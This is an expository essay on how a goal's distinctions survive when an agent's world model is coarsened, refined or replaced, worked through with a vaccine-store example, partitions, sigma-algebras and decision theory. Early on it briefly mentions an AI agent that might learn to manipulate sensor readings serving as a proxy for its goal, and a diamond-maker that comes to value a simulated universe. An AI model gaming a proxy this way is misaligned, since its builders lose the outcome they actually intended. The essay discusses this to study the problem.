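# Which distinctions a goal needs when the model of the world changes

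## How a change of model can leave a goal undefined or misread

An agent (a person, a company or a computer program) plans using a model, which describes the ways the world could be and how likely each one is under each action the agent might take. A goal ranks these possibilities. Whoever writes the goal normally uses the model's terms, because no others are available, so the goal can include only distinctions that are in the model. But models change when scientists give up theories, engineers drop variables to make a calculation run, or learning programs update their models with new data. The old goal may then rank the options as before, rank them differently, or fail to rank them at all. Results that help to tell these cases apart are spread across decision theory, the study of causal models, reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards)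 and a smaller literature on the foundations of artificial agents.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of those movements. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined, its new model may not refer to atoms at all, and the function would have no input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects its model uses to describe the world. The programmer could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory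 because the builders care about the region of space, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

A goal can also stay well defined but pick out the wrong thing, and this failure is harder to see than an undefined goal. *Ontology identification*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, describes a program built to make as much diamond as possible. Its model treats carbon atoms as basic objects, and its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. Suppose the program can only consider hypotheses in which everything consists of classical atoms, and it then encounters the evidence for nuclear physics. The simplest hypothesis left to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the program's camera. The goal still applies under that hypothesis,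 so the program tries to maximize diamond in the imagined universe that contains the computer and gives no value to diamonds in ours. The example is deliberately unrealistic, but the article adds that a working diamond-maker would meet the problem long before it discovered any physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Temperature may carry over to a new model more easily than de Blanc suggests. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a quantity in one model must also be recoverable from another. In a gas at thermal equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from any one of several chunks that lie far apart, and once it is known, the details of one chunk carry no further information about the details of another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a quantity with these two properties is a function of the hidden variables of any other model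 that makes the same predictions about the chunks and whose hidden variables explain whatever the chunks have in common. They also prove that only quantities with both properties have this guarantee. So a quantum physicist can still talk about the temperature of a room. But few goals concern anything that has these properties as clearly as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, and for the rest one has to check which distinctions the goal uses and which the new model keeps.

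### A store with sixteen states

This is hard to do by hand in physics, so the example here is a store that holds a batch of vaccine. The vaccine is intact or spoiled, the air is cold or warm, the door is open or closed, and the walls are white or blue. A *state* is one complete description of the world at the model's level of detail, such as "intact, cold, closed, white". Four features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, which are numbered in the table.

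| | Closed, white | Closed, blue | Open, white | Open, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, cold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Intact, warm | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Spoiled, cold | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Spoiled, warm | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The manager cares only that the vaccine is intact. A utility function *u* represents this goal by giving each state a number, 1 for states 1 to 8 and 0 for states 9 to 16.

A *partition* puts each state into exactly one set, called a *cell*. Sorting the store's states by air temperature gives a partition with two cells, {1–4, 9–12} for cold and {5–8, 13–16} for warm. *Coarsening* a partition merges cells, as when the manager stops noting the colour of the walls. *Refining* it splits cells, as when the manager starts noting whether the door is open.

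Most choices lead to a given state only with some probability. A *lottery* is a list of states with a probability for each. For example, running the backup generator might lead to state 1 with probability 0.95 and to state 13 with probability 0.05. A lottery's *expected utility* is the sum of its states' utilities, each multiplied by the state's probability, here 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The scale is partly arbitrary, because *au* + *b* ranks lotteries in the same order as *u* for any positive *a* and any *b*. With 4*u* + 1, for instance, the generator's expected utility is 4.8 instead of 0.95, but every other lottery's is rescaled in the same way. Decision theorists say that *u* is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

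A change of scale that keeps only the order of the prizes can change how gambles compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even chance of 2 or 4 is worth 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 is worth 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four prizes keep their order, but the second gamble is now worth 5 and comes out ahead.

The usual model for choices made over time is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. The store example becomes an MDP once the manager adds an action, such as "close the door", and the probability that the air then cools. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. One rule in a policy for the store might be "if the air is warm, close the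 door".

### Coarsening, refinement and replacement

Coarsening can be harmless. If the model drops the colour of the walls, state 1 merges with state 2, state 3 with state 4, and so on, leaving eight cells. Both states in each cell have the same utility, so the cell can take that utility. If the model instead drops the condition of the vaccine, state 1 merges with state 9, state 2 with state 10, and so on. That also leaves eight cells, but each contains one state worth 1 and one worth 0, so the goal no longer determines a utility for any of them.

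The manager could fill the gap with an average. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the value of a coarse description is the average value of the finer ones it covers, each weighted by its probability given the coarse one. But these weights depend on what has happened to the store. A closed, cold, white store is more likely to contain good vaccine after a week on the generator than after a week without power and an hour of frost, so one fixed average will not work for both.

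Making a model coarser can remove options as well as values. Dietrich's *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2018) describes an act that makes someone rich if a coin lands heads and poor otherwise. An agent whose model no longer includes the coin cannot represent this act, because a single state in that model would have to lead to both wealth and poverty.

A refinement instead splits old states into finer ones. Suppose a laboratory test reveals that intact vaccine comes in full strength and half strength. States 1 to 8 each split in two, and the store now has 24 states. The goal still gives a number to every state, because each new state lies inside exactly one old state and can inherit its value. A half-strength dose therefore counts as much as a full-strength one. The manager may agree with this, but was never asked. The diamond-maker has the same problem with carbon-14, which forms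 the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A goal written before anyone knew of neutrons does not settle whether carbon-14 should count.

In a *replacement*, the new states overlap the old ones without fitting inside them or containing them. Suppose the manager discards the list of sixteen and records only whether the vials have spent under 1 hour, 1 to 24 hours, or more than 24 hours above 8 degrees. The middle band includes both intact and spoiled batches, and intact batches also appear in at least one other band.

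In a milder replacement, the new model adds a possibility that the old one left out. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, calls this expansion and distinguishes it from refinement, which divides an existing possibility into finer ones. Someone who sorts people's politics into left and right refines that scheme by splitting the left into libertarian and authoritarian. An example of expansion is a person who knows only liberals, centrists and conservatives and then acquires the concept of a leftist. For the store, the new possibility might be a burglary that leaves no vaccine. This seventeenth state is not part of any of the original sixteen, and the goal assigns it no number, though the original states keep theirs.

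The kind of change a scientific discovery brings is debatable. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, classes the move from atomic to subatomic theory as a change of granularity, in which the new model describes the same environment in more detail. In De Blanc's version of nearly the same move, the agent's new model contains essentially no atoms. The difference depends on whether anyone can write a rule that maps each new state to one old state. Such a rule exists for carbon atoms and protons (a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons), so that change is a refinement. Whether one exists for atoms and quantum states is much less clear. Pärnpuu's granularity category is also broad enough to include theories whose terms do not translate into each other.

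### How much of the ranking survives

Suppose the manager's new model no longer includes the condition of the vaccine. The manager has to assign a number to each cell, and gives 1 to cold air and 0 to warm, so cold air becomes a proxy for intact vaccine. The manager has three options: run the generator, prop the door open and pack the vials into an ice chest, or do nothing.

| Option | Chance of intact vaccine (the goal) | Chance of cold air (the stand-in) |
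|---|---|---|
| Run the generator | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pack the ice chest | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both columns rank the available options in the same order, but they don't rank all lotteries the same way. A plan that tosses a coin to choose between running the generator and doing nothing scores 0.675 under both the goal and the stand-in, but the ice chest scores higher than that under the goal and lower under the stand-in. The stand-in also misranks individual states, placing spoiled vaccine in cold air (state 9) above intact vaccine in warm air (state 5).

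If the packing takes longer and the chance of cold air with the ice chest falls to 0.30, the stand-in ranks the ice chest below doing nothing, and only its top choice is still correct. Suppose there is also a fourth option, leaving the vials in the sun while someone fits a second cooler, with a 0.05 chance of intact vaccine and a 0.99 chance of cold air. The stand-in ranks this option first, although it is the worst option under the goal.

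These are the three *grades of preservation*. From strongest to weakest, a change of model may keep the ranking of all lotteries, the ranking of the available options, or only the best option. The strongest grade holds whatever options are added later. The two weaker grades hold for a particular list of options, and the manager's stand-in lost both although it did not change.

For MDPs, researchers have worked out how far the rewards can change at each grade while the states stay fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) cover the two ends of the scale in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their results use potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(*s*) to every state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the factor by which the MDP discounts each later step. Over a whole history, the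 discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. Two reward functions rank all lotteries over histories alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every possible starting state, a positive scale factor, and changes to the rewards for moves that can never happen.

More changes to a reward function are safe if only the ranking of policies must stay the same. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and moving reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Suppose opening a door is equally likely to let in cold or warm air. Rewards of 1 for cold and 0 for warm give every policy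 the same average as a reward of 0.5 for either. A lottery that guaranteed cold air would distinguish the two reward functions, but no policy can produce that lottery.

Skalse and colleagues show that if only the best policies have to stay the same, the rewards may change in any way that leaves the same actions optimal in every state. They see a danger in relying on this freedom. Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. In the store example, if the generator breaks down after the slow packing has pushed the ice chest into last place, a manager who follows the stand-in does nothing, and the vaccine's chance of survival is 0.40 when it could have been 0.80.

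The same caution applies to models that a program learns. MuZero, a reinforcement-learning program, plans with a value-equivalent model, which is trained to give correct values for policies but need not describe the rest of the environment correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a model can be sufficient for a restricted set of policies but inadequate as a general description of the environment. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are value-equivalent, until only the true one is left. In experiments on MuZero, *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that the learned model was poor at evaluating unseen policies, which limited how far planning with it could improve on MuZero's existing policy. MuZero partly compensates by steering its search towards actions where the model is more accurate.

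## Writing a goal's distinctions as a partition or a sigma-algebra

The store manager's utility function assigns 1 to states 1 to 8 and 0 to the other eight, states 9 to 16. These two groups are the cells of the manager's goal partition. In general, the *goal partition* of a utility function *u* puts two states *s* and *t* in the same cell exactly when *u*(*s*) = *u*(*t*). Each cell is a level set of *u*, the set of all states with a particular utility. Since every state has exactly one utility, the level sets cover all the states and never overlap.

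A model keeps a goal's distinctions if each of the model's cells lies inside a single cell of the goal partition. In that case *u* is *measurable* with respect to the model, and anyone who knows the model's cell knows the utility. The model without wall colour keeps the goal's distinctions, but the model without the vaccine's condition does not. The coarsest model that keeps them is the goal partition itself, which has two cells.

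### What the partition leaves out

The goal partition shows which states a model has to keep apart, but not which of them are better. A saboteur who wants the vaccine spoiled assigns utility 0 to states 1 to 8 and utility 1 to states 9 to 16, and so has the same goal partition as the manager but ranks all lotteries in the opposite order. These are the only two rankings possible with this two-cell goal partition, because every utility function that has it is a positive affine transformation of either the manager's or the saboteur's.

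The partition gains a third cell if the manager also wants the door closed to deter thieves. Suppose intact vaccine and a closed door are worth 1 each. States 1, 2, 5 and 6 have both and are worth 2. States 11, 12, 15 and 16 have neither and are worth 0. The other eight states have exactly one of the two, so they share a cell worth 1.

There are six ways to rank three cells, and within each ranking the middle value can lie anywhere between the other two. Moving that value can change which gambles are better even if the ranking stays the same, so a person who carries a goal into a new model has to carry the values as well as the cells.

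The middle cell also depends on an exact tie. If intact vaccine counts for 1.01 and a closed door for 1, intact vaccine behind an open door is worth slightly more than spoiled vaccine behind a closed one, and the cell splits. A manager who is unsure of the weights does better to keep all four combinations of the two features separate. These form the *coarsest common refinement* of the partition by condition and the partition by door, and every utility function that depends only on the two features is measurable with respect to it.

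### Why two cells are usually too few

In the standard AI planning programs of the 1980s and early 1990s, a goal was a condition to make true, which amounts to partitioning outcomes into two cells. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that this is too crude because it gives a planner no reason to prefer one successful plan to another, and no guidance when no plan succeeds. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these are worse than many outcomes without bananas, but an analyst who judges the monkey by its two-cell goal would find nothing wrong with its choices.

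Wellman and Doyle replace the two cells with a preference "all else being equal", which depends on how one describes the outcomes. Their example uses three independent facts: whether someone is wearing a raincoat, whether that person is out in the rain, and whether the person's dog has fleas. The person prefers to wear the coat in the rain and to leave it off otherwise. If these three facts are the attributes, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the preference depends on whether the person is out in the rain.

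Now suppose someone describes the same eight outcomes by four attributes: the coat, the fleas, "coat on and not in the rain" and "coat off and not in the rain". Out of the rain, putting on or taking off the coat also changes the last two attributes. Only outcomes in the rain can then be compared with everything but the coat held fixed, so wearing the coat becomes a goal, even though the outcomes and the preferences among them haven't changed. The goal partition avoids this problem because it depends only on which outcomes are equally good, however they are described.

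### Goals about histories and lotteries

Some goals depend on more than the present state. If the manager wants the air never to have been warm, a store that is cold now may still fail the goal, so the utility function has to apply to histories. Over three days, the sixteen states allow 16³ = 4,096 histories. Eight states have cold air, so 8³ = 512 histories satisfy the goal and 3,584 do not. The goal partition again has two cells, but a model that records only today's state cannot distinguish them.

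Game theorists group histories for a slightly different purpose, which is to identify the past events that still matter to the players' payoffs. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, use the coarsest partition of histories for which each player's decision problem depends only on the history's cell whenever all the other players' strategies do. Because this definition refers to the partition itself, it is not obvious that exactly one such partition exists. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, notes that Maskin and Tirole's proof of uniqueness does not apply when players have infinitely many actions or cannot condition on the date, and proves existence and uniqueness for these cases.

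Their partition can be finer than a goal partition because it has to support future choices. For example, the vaccine may be intact so far in two histories, one ending in cold air and the other in warm air. If nothing more happened, the manager would value them equally. But the vaccine may soon spoil in warm air, so the manager has to act, and a partition for making decisions must separate the two histories.

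Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, derive states from a goal. They define an experience as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on experiences. Two distributions are equivalent if each is at least as desirable as the other. They call each class of equally desirable distributions a *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

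The longer version that Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) published under the same title gives an example with two levers, each with a fixed probability of winning. The goal concerns only the expected number of wins. Suppose the left lever wins with probability 0.6 and the right with 0.2, and the agent pulls ten times. Choosing a lever by a fair coin toss before each pull gives 4 expected wins, and so does pulling the left lever five times and then the right lever five times. The two policies produce different distributions over experiences, but these distributions belong to the same telic state.

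The store manager's utility function divides states into two cells, but it divides lotteries into one cell for every probability of intact vaccine from 0 to 1. Telic states also cover preferences that no utility function on states can express. For example, an inspector might require at least a 0.9 chance of intact vaccine and otherwise be indifferent. These preferences divide lotteries into two cells. Expected utility cannot do this because it varies continuously with the probabilities and so cannot jump at 0.9.

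The definition requires preferences to be transitive, but Amir and colleagues acknowledge reports that people's economic choices sometimes are not. They reply that people choose based on samples from the distributions, so chance variation in the samples can make consistent preferences look inconsistent. That may explain noisy choices. It does not explain a manager who is truly indifferent between 4.0 and 4.1 degrees, between 4.1 and 4.2, and so on, but is not indifferent between 4 and 8. This indifference is not transitive, so it does not divide the temperatures into cells.

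Amir and colleagues also tried to recover goals from behaviour. They analysed an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The amount of sugar water and the delay before it came varied. The researchers scored each rat's history by a weighted sum of three differences: large minus small amounts, short minus long delays, and right minus left pokes. For each rat, they found the weights that gave its actual history the highest score. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. Because the researchers chose the three features beforehand, the method could estimate how much each one mattered to a rat but could not discover any other distinction.

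Two later papers, *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), use the same definition. The 2024 paper weighs how detailed such a partition is against how much control the agent has over which cell it reaches.

### Sigma-algebras for infinitely many states

A list of cells is enough for sixteen states. But a temperature can be any number in a range, and the probability of any exact temperature, such as 5 degrees, is usually zero. Adding up these zeros doesn't give the probability of a temperature between 2 and 8 degrees, so probability theory assigns probabilities directly to sets of states. It can't always do this consistently for every set, so defining a model includes choosing which sets have probabilities. These sets form a *sigma-algebra*, a collection closed under complement and countable union.

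A goal has its own sigma-algebra, the one generated by *u*. It is written σ(*u*) and is the smallest sigma-algebra that contains, for every number *c*, the set of states with utility above *c*. Each set in it corresponds to a yes-or-no question about how well things have gone. For the store, σ(*u*) contains four sets: the empty set, {1–8}, {9–16} and all sixteen states. A finite partition with *k* cells generates a sigma-algebra of 2ᵏ sets, one for each subset of the cells, so the eight-cell model without wall colour generates 256.

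The goal is measurable in a model when the model's sigma-algebra contains σ(*u*). The four sets of the store's goal are among those 256, but the model that omits the vaccine's condition generates a different 256 sets that do not include {1–8}. By the Doob-Dynkin lemma, which Gottwald and Braun (2024) discuss in *On the Structure of Information*, a goal that is measurable with respect to a model's readings is a function of those readings, which is the infinite version of reading the utility off the cell.

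Representing information by sigma-algebras can make a decision-maker appear to prefer less information to more, as Dubra and Echenique (2004) show in *Information is not about measurability*. Aletti and Saada (2009) work through an example in *Approximation of target problems in Blackwell spaces*. The state is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker should take action 1 if *x* is less than ½ and action 2 otherwise. One source of information gives the exact value of *x*, so its partition has a separate cell for every point. Another gives only the half in which *x* lies, so its partition has two cells, [0, ½) and [½, 1]. The partition into single points is the finest possible, and anyone who learns *x* can choose correctly.

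The smallest sigma-algebra that contains every cell of the partition into single points consists of the countable sets and their complements. It must contain these sets because a sigma-algebra is closed under countable unions and complements, and it contains no others because these sets already form a sigma-algebra. The interval [0, ½) and its complement are both uncountable, so this sigma-algebra does not contain [0, ½), although the one generated by the two-cell partition does.

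Suppose *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the correct action pays 1 and the wrong one 0. A rule that uses only the points' sigma-algebra must choose the same action everywhere except on a countable set. Since a countable set has probability zero, such a rule is right with probability ½. A rule that uses the two-cell partition can always be right. On this account of information, the decision-maker would pay up to ½ to learn which half *x* is in instead of its exact value.

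The mistake is in the step from cells to sigma-algebra. Gottwald and Braun avoid it by using all the measurable sets in which membership depends only on the cell, rather than the smallest sigma-algebra containing the cells. This works for any partition whose cells can be separated by a countable list of such sets. For single points, the open intervals with rational endpoints are such a list, and the sigma-algebra contains every interval, including [0, ½). A finer partition again gives a larger sigma-algebra, apart from differences of probability zero. Aletti and Saada instead restrict the state space to one in which two sigma-algebras with countable lists of generators must be equal if they have the same smallest non-empty sets.

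It is safer to generate a goal's sigma-algebra from *u* itself than from the cells of the goal partition. If *u*(*x*) = *x*, every point has its own utility, so the cells are single points. The smallest sigma-algebra that contains them does not include the set of points with utility below ½, but σ(*u*) does. In a model with finitely or countably many cells, the two sigma-algebras are the same, so the goal partition is a complete description.

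### Goals without a finest level of description

So far, the utility function has needed states as its inputs. The decision theory that Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s needs no states. It applies preferences directly to propositions, such as "the vials stayed cold" or "the manager runs the generator", which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Bolker's version has no finest level, because every possible proposition follows from a more specific one that is also possible. The sixteen-state store does not meet this condition, because no possible proposition in that model is more specific than state 1.

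The central assumption is the *averaging axiom*. Let *A* and *B* be propositions that cannot both be true. If *A* is preferable to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" ranks below *A* and above *B*; if *A* and *B* are equally desirable, so is "*A* or *B*". Another axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to tell from preferences alone whether two propositions are equally likely. Take two incompatible propositions that are equally desirable, and join each by "or" to a third that is better or worse. If the two results are equally desirable, the original propositions have the same probability. From these axioms and some continuity conditions, Bolker proved that a probability *P* and a desirability *U* exist that represent the preferences. For incompatible *A* and *B* that are not both impossible, they satisfy

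*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose "the vials stayed cold" has probability 0.6 and desirability 0.9, and "the vials warmed briefly" has probability 0.2 and desirability 0.3. Then "one or the other happened" has desirability (0.54 + 0.06) / 0.8 = 0.75. The manager can also split the first proposition into "the vials stayed cold on mains power", with probability 0.4 and desirability 0.95, and "the vials stayed cold on the generator", with probability 0.2 and desirability 0.8. The weighted average is (0.38 + 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.9, as before. The manager could keep splitting propositions this way without ever having to derive their values from states that can't be split further.

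The goal *u*(*x*) = *x* also fits this framework. The propositions are the sets of numbers with positive probability, and two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of probability zero. A set's desirability is the average of *x* within it. Single points have probability zero, so they are not propositions. Every proposition can be split into a lower and an upper part with different averages, so none is uniform in value. The goal therefore has no cells in this framework, but it still ranks every proposition by desirability.

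Demski (2020) uses the framework in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to argue against a view the post calls reductive utility. On this view, possible worlds are physical configurations of the universe, and a rational agent's preferences are a computable function from these worlds to numbers. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function must include a procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski argues that an agent only needs to evaluate the propositions it can think about, and that propositions about tables and chairs have the same standing as propositions about quarks.

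Demski's main example is a utility function that no program can compute. An agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A world can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it reaches a 1, but no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. The agent can still estimate its utility and revise the estimate each day. If it gives probability 0.2 to never pressing and 0.8 × 2⁻ᵗ to pressing on day *t*, its expected utility starts at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After two days without a press, the two possibilities are equally likely and the estimate is 0. After five days it is about −7.8.

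A review posted beneath *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions how far this example generalises. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random on the first day, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite run of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. The agent's expected utility is therefore uncomputable, as the utility function was.

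The review's objection about ontology is more damaging. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms do not specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions, or how desirabilities should change as the agent learns. A utility function can also take everyday states, rather than quarks, as its inputs, with physics as a more detailed account of how those states change. In reply to a critic, Demski conceded that the post shows only that one view of utility functions has a possibly more useful alternative. The alternative makes refinement easier to describe, since new propositions may differ in value as long as their probability-weighted average equals the value of the proposition they refine. Replacement is as hard as before. If the manager's new model records only the hours that the vials spent above 8 degrees, it contains no proposition that the vaccine is intact, so the desirability that the manager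 attached to that proposition no longer applies to anything in the model.

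## When merging states keeps the ranking of options

A model that merges states into cells can describe a lottery only by the probability of each cell. If the store manager's model has one cell for intact vaccine and one for spoiled, it describes a lottery over sixteen states by two probabilities. With finitely many states, a coarse model can reproduce the expected-utility ranking of all lotteries if and only if utility is constant on each of its cells, that is, if the goal is measurable in the model.

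To prove the "if" part, let *p*(*s*) be a lottery's probability for state *s*, and let *P*(*C*) be the total probability of the states in cell *C*. Suppose every state in *C* has the same utility, *v*(*C*). Grouping the states by cell gives

Σₛ *p*(*s*)*u*(*s*) = Σ_C *P*(*C*)*v*(*C*).

The right-hand side uses only cell probabilities and cell values, so every lottery has the same expected utility in the coarse model as in the fine one.

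For the "only if" part, suppose some cell contains two states *s* and *t* with *u*(*s*) greater than *u*(*t*). The lottery that yields *s* for certain and the one that yields *t* for certain both give that cell probability 1 and every other cell probability 0. Their descriptions in the coarse model are therefore identical, so it has to rank them equally, but the goal ranks *s* higher. Changing the cell values or replacing expected utility with another rule would not help, because any rule would have the same input in both cases.

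The coarse model must also keep the goal's cell values, up to a change of scale, because the order of the cells alone does not determine how gambles compare.

### Averages that work for the available options

The proof relies on options that guarantee a particular outcome, and the manager may have none. A coarse model can sometimes rank the available options correctly even though utility varies within its cells.

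Suppose intact vaccine is either full-strength, with utility 1.1, or weakened, with utility 0.6, and spoiled vaccine is worth 0. (How the manager could arrive at 1.1 and 0.6 is a separate problem.) For an option *a*, let *Pₐ*(*C*) be its probability of leading to cell *C*, and let *vₐ*(*C*) be the average utility in *C*, weighted by how likely *a* makes each state given that the outcome is in *C*. Then for any partition at all,

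*EU*(*a*) = Σ_C *Pₐ*(*C*)*vₐ*(*C*).

This is the averaging rule of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, applied to one option at a time. *vₐ*(*C*) may change from option to option, but the coarse model has only one number for each cell. If every option that can reach a cell gives the same conditional distribution inside it, the averages agree and the coarse model is exact. For example, the manufacturer might weaken 20% of batches before delivery, and the manager's choices might not affect which intact batches are weak. Intact vaccine is then worth 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 under every option, and a manager who records only "intact" or "spoiled" loses no information needed to compare the options.

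The same number works for any plan that chooses among these options at random, since mixing options that share a conditional distribution doesn't change that distribution. It may not work for a new option. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because only the averages have to agree. If there were a medium strength worth 0.85, an option that always produced it could share a cell value with one that produced full-strength and weakened vaccine equally often.

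### A reversal

Now suppose the options do affect the vaccine's strength. Option A is a refrigerator that spoils some batches but keeps most of the others at full strength. Option B is a freezer that spoils fewer batches but leaves more batches weakened.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vaccine is intact | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Share of intact vaccine at full strength | 80% | 40% |
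| Average utility of intact vaccine | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Value in the coarse model (intact = 1) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility in the fine model | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The coarse model ranks B first, and the fine model ranks A first by a wide margin. The value of 1 for intact vaccine is the correct average for A, so a manager who had used only the refrigerator would have good evidence for it.

If intact vaccine is worth *v* and spoiled vaccine 0, A scores 0.90*v* and B scores 0.95*v* in the coarse model. B comes first for every positive *v*, so changing *v* can't correct the ranking. The manager needs some information about the vaccine's strength. A rough figure is enough here, because B is better only if at least about 69.5% of its intact vaccine is at full strength.

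### How large the error can be

A manager who can't measure strength can still limit the damage. Let the coarse model value each cell at some number *v*(*C*) between the lowest and highest utilities in it, and let *R*(*C*) be the difference between those two utilities. The average *vₐ*(*C*) lies in the same interval, so the two numbers differ by at most *R*(*C*). The error in the option's value is therefore at most

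Σ_C *Pₐ*(*C*)*R*(*C*),

which is never more than the largest range in any one cell. The range is 0.5 for intact vaccine and 0 for spoiled, so B's error can't exceed 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Its actual error is 0.19. Valuing each cell at the midpoint of its range halves the bound.

A ranking of two options is safe when the gap between their values in the coarse model exceeds the sum of their errors. The higher option then stays ahead even if the model overstates its value by its full error and understates the lower option's value by its full error. The reversal was possible because the gap between A and B was only 0.05. Work on causal bandits, in which an agent learns by trial which intervention gives the highest reward, uses a similar gap condition.

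The test can also confirm a ranking. Suppose the third option is to do nothing, which leaves the vaccine intact with probability 0.40. If intact vaccine is given its midpoint value of 0.85, B scores 0.8075 with an error of at most 0.2375, and doing nothing scores 0.34 with an error of at most 0.10. The gap is 0.4675 and the errors sum to at most 0.3375, so B is better whatever share of the vaccine each option weakens. A pair that fails the test may still be in the right order, but the coarse model alone isn't enough to show that.

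### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the problem of merged states in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every state, and the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. He intended the theory for *small worlds*, simplified decision problems in which a person can list the relevant states and plan ahead. His standard of correctness was the *grand world*, an imagined model that leaves nothing out.

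Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, uses Savage's omelet example to explain how small worlds relate to grand worlds. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Drechsler then adds a refinement from the statistician Glenn Shafer, in which a guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. The state "good" splits into "good and fresh" and "good and stale", so the consequence "six-egg omelet" becomes a gamble between a superb omelet and an ordinary one. In Savage's terms, a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world.

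A small world is a real *microcosm* if the utility of each of its consequences equals the expected utility of the corresponding grand-world act, and each of its events has the same probability in both worlds. Drechsler reports Savage's finding that if the person's preferences obey the axioms, the utilities always agree but the probabilities may not. If the probabilities differ, the small world is only a *pseudo-microcosm*.

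Suppose the power is equally likely to stay on or fail, and a crate of vaccine is full-strength if the power stays on and weakened if the power fails. The manager's small world has two states, power on and power failed, and two consequences, "a crate" and "nothing". It does not distinguish a full-strength crate from a weakened one. A crate for certain is worth 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.85. A crate only if the power stays on is worth 0.55, and a crate only if it fails is worth 0.30.

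An observer who assumes that a crate is equally good in both states will infer from these preferences that the power stays on with probability 0.55 / 0.85, or about 0.65. With that probability and a value of 0.85 for a crate, the observer ranks every act in the small world correctly. The mistake matters when someone uses the probability for another purpose. For example, insurance that costs 0.4 units of utility and pays 1 if the power fails is worth buying at the true failure probability of 0.5, but the observer would reject it at the inferred 0.35. A pseudo-microcosm can therefore rank the available options correctly and still misrank a new one.

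Shafer objected that nobody can check whether a small world's probabilities agree with those of the grand world, and called the grand world "an outrageous fiction". Drechsler adds that every model abstracts from something, so it is unclear how a model could be infinitely refined. These objections count against using the grand world as a practical test, but we can still compare a model with one that is one step finer, and we only had to make that comparison in the crates example.

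The philosopher James Joyce also pictures a series of refinements that leads from a small world to a grand one. According to Allwein, Yang and Harrison (2011), in *Qualitative Decision Theory via Channel Theory*, the agent has reached a grand world when there is no outcome *O* and no proposition *X* such that the agent strictly prefers "*O* and *X*" to "*O* and not *X*". The outcome "intact vaccine" doesn't meet this condition, because the manager prefers it with "and at full strength" added. The condition is a version of constant utility on cells, extended to every proposition, including those the agent has not thought of. Before the laboratory test that revealed the two strengths, the manager would have had no reason to doubt that "intact" met it. A laboratory test like this can therefore show that a model needs refining, but not that it needs no further refining.

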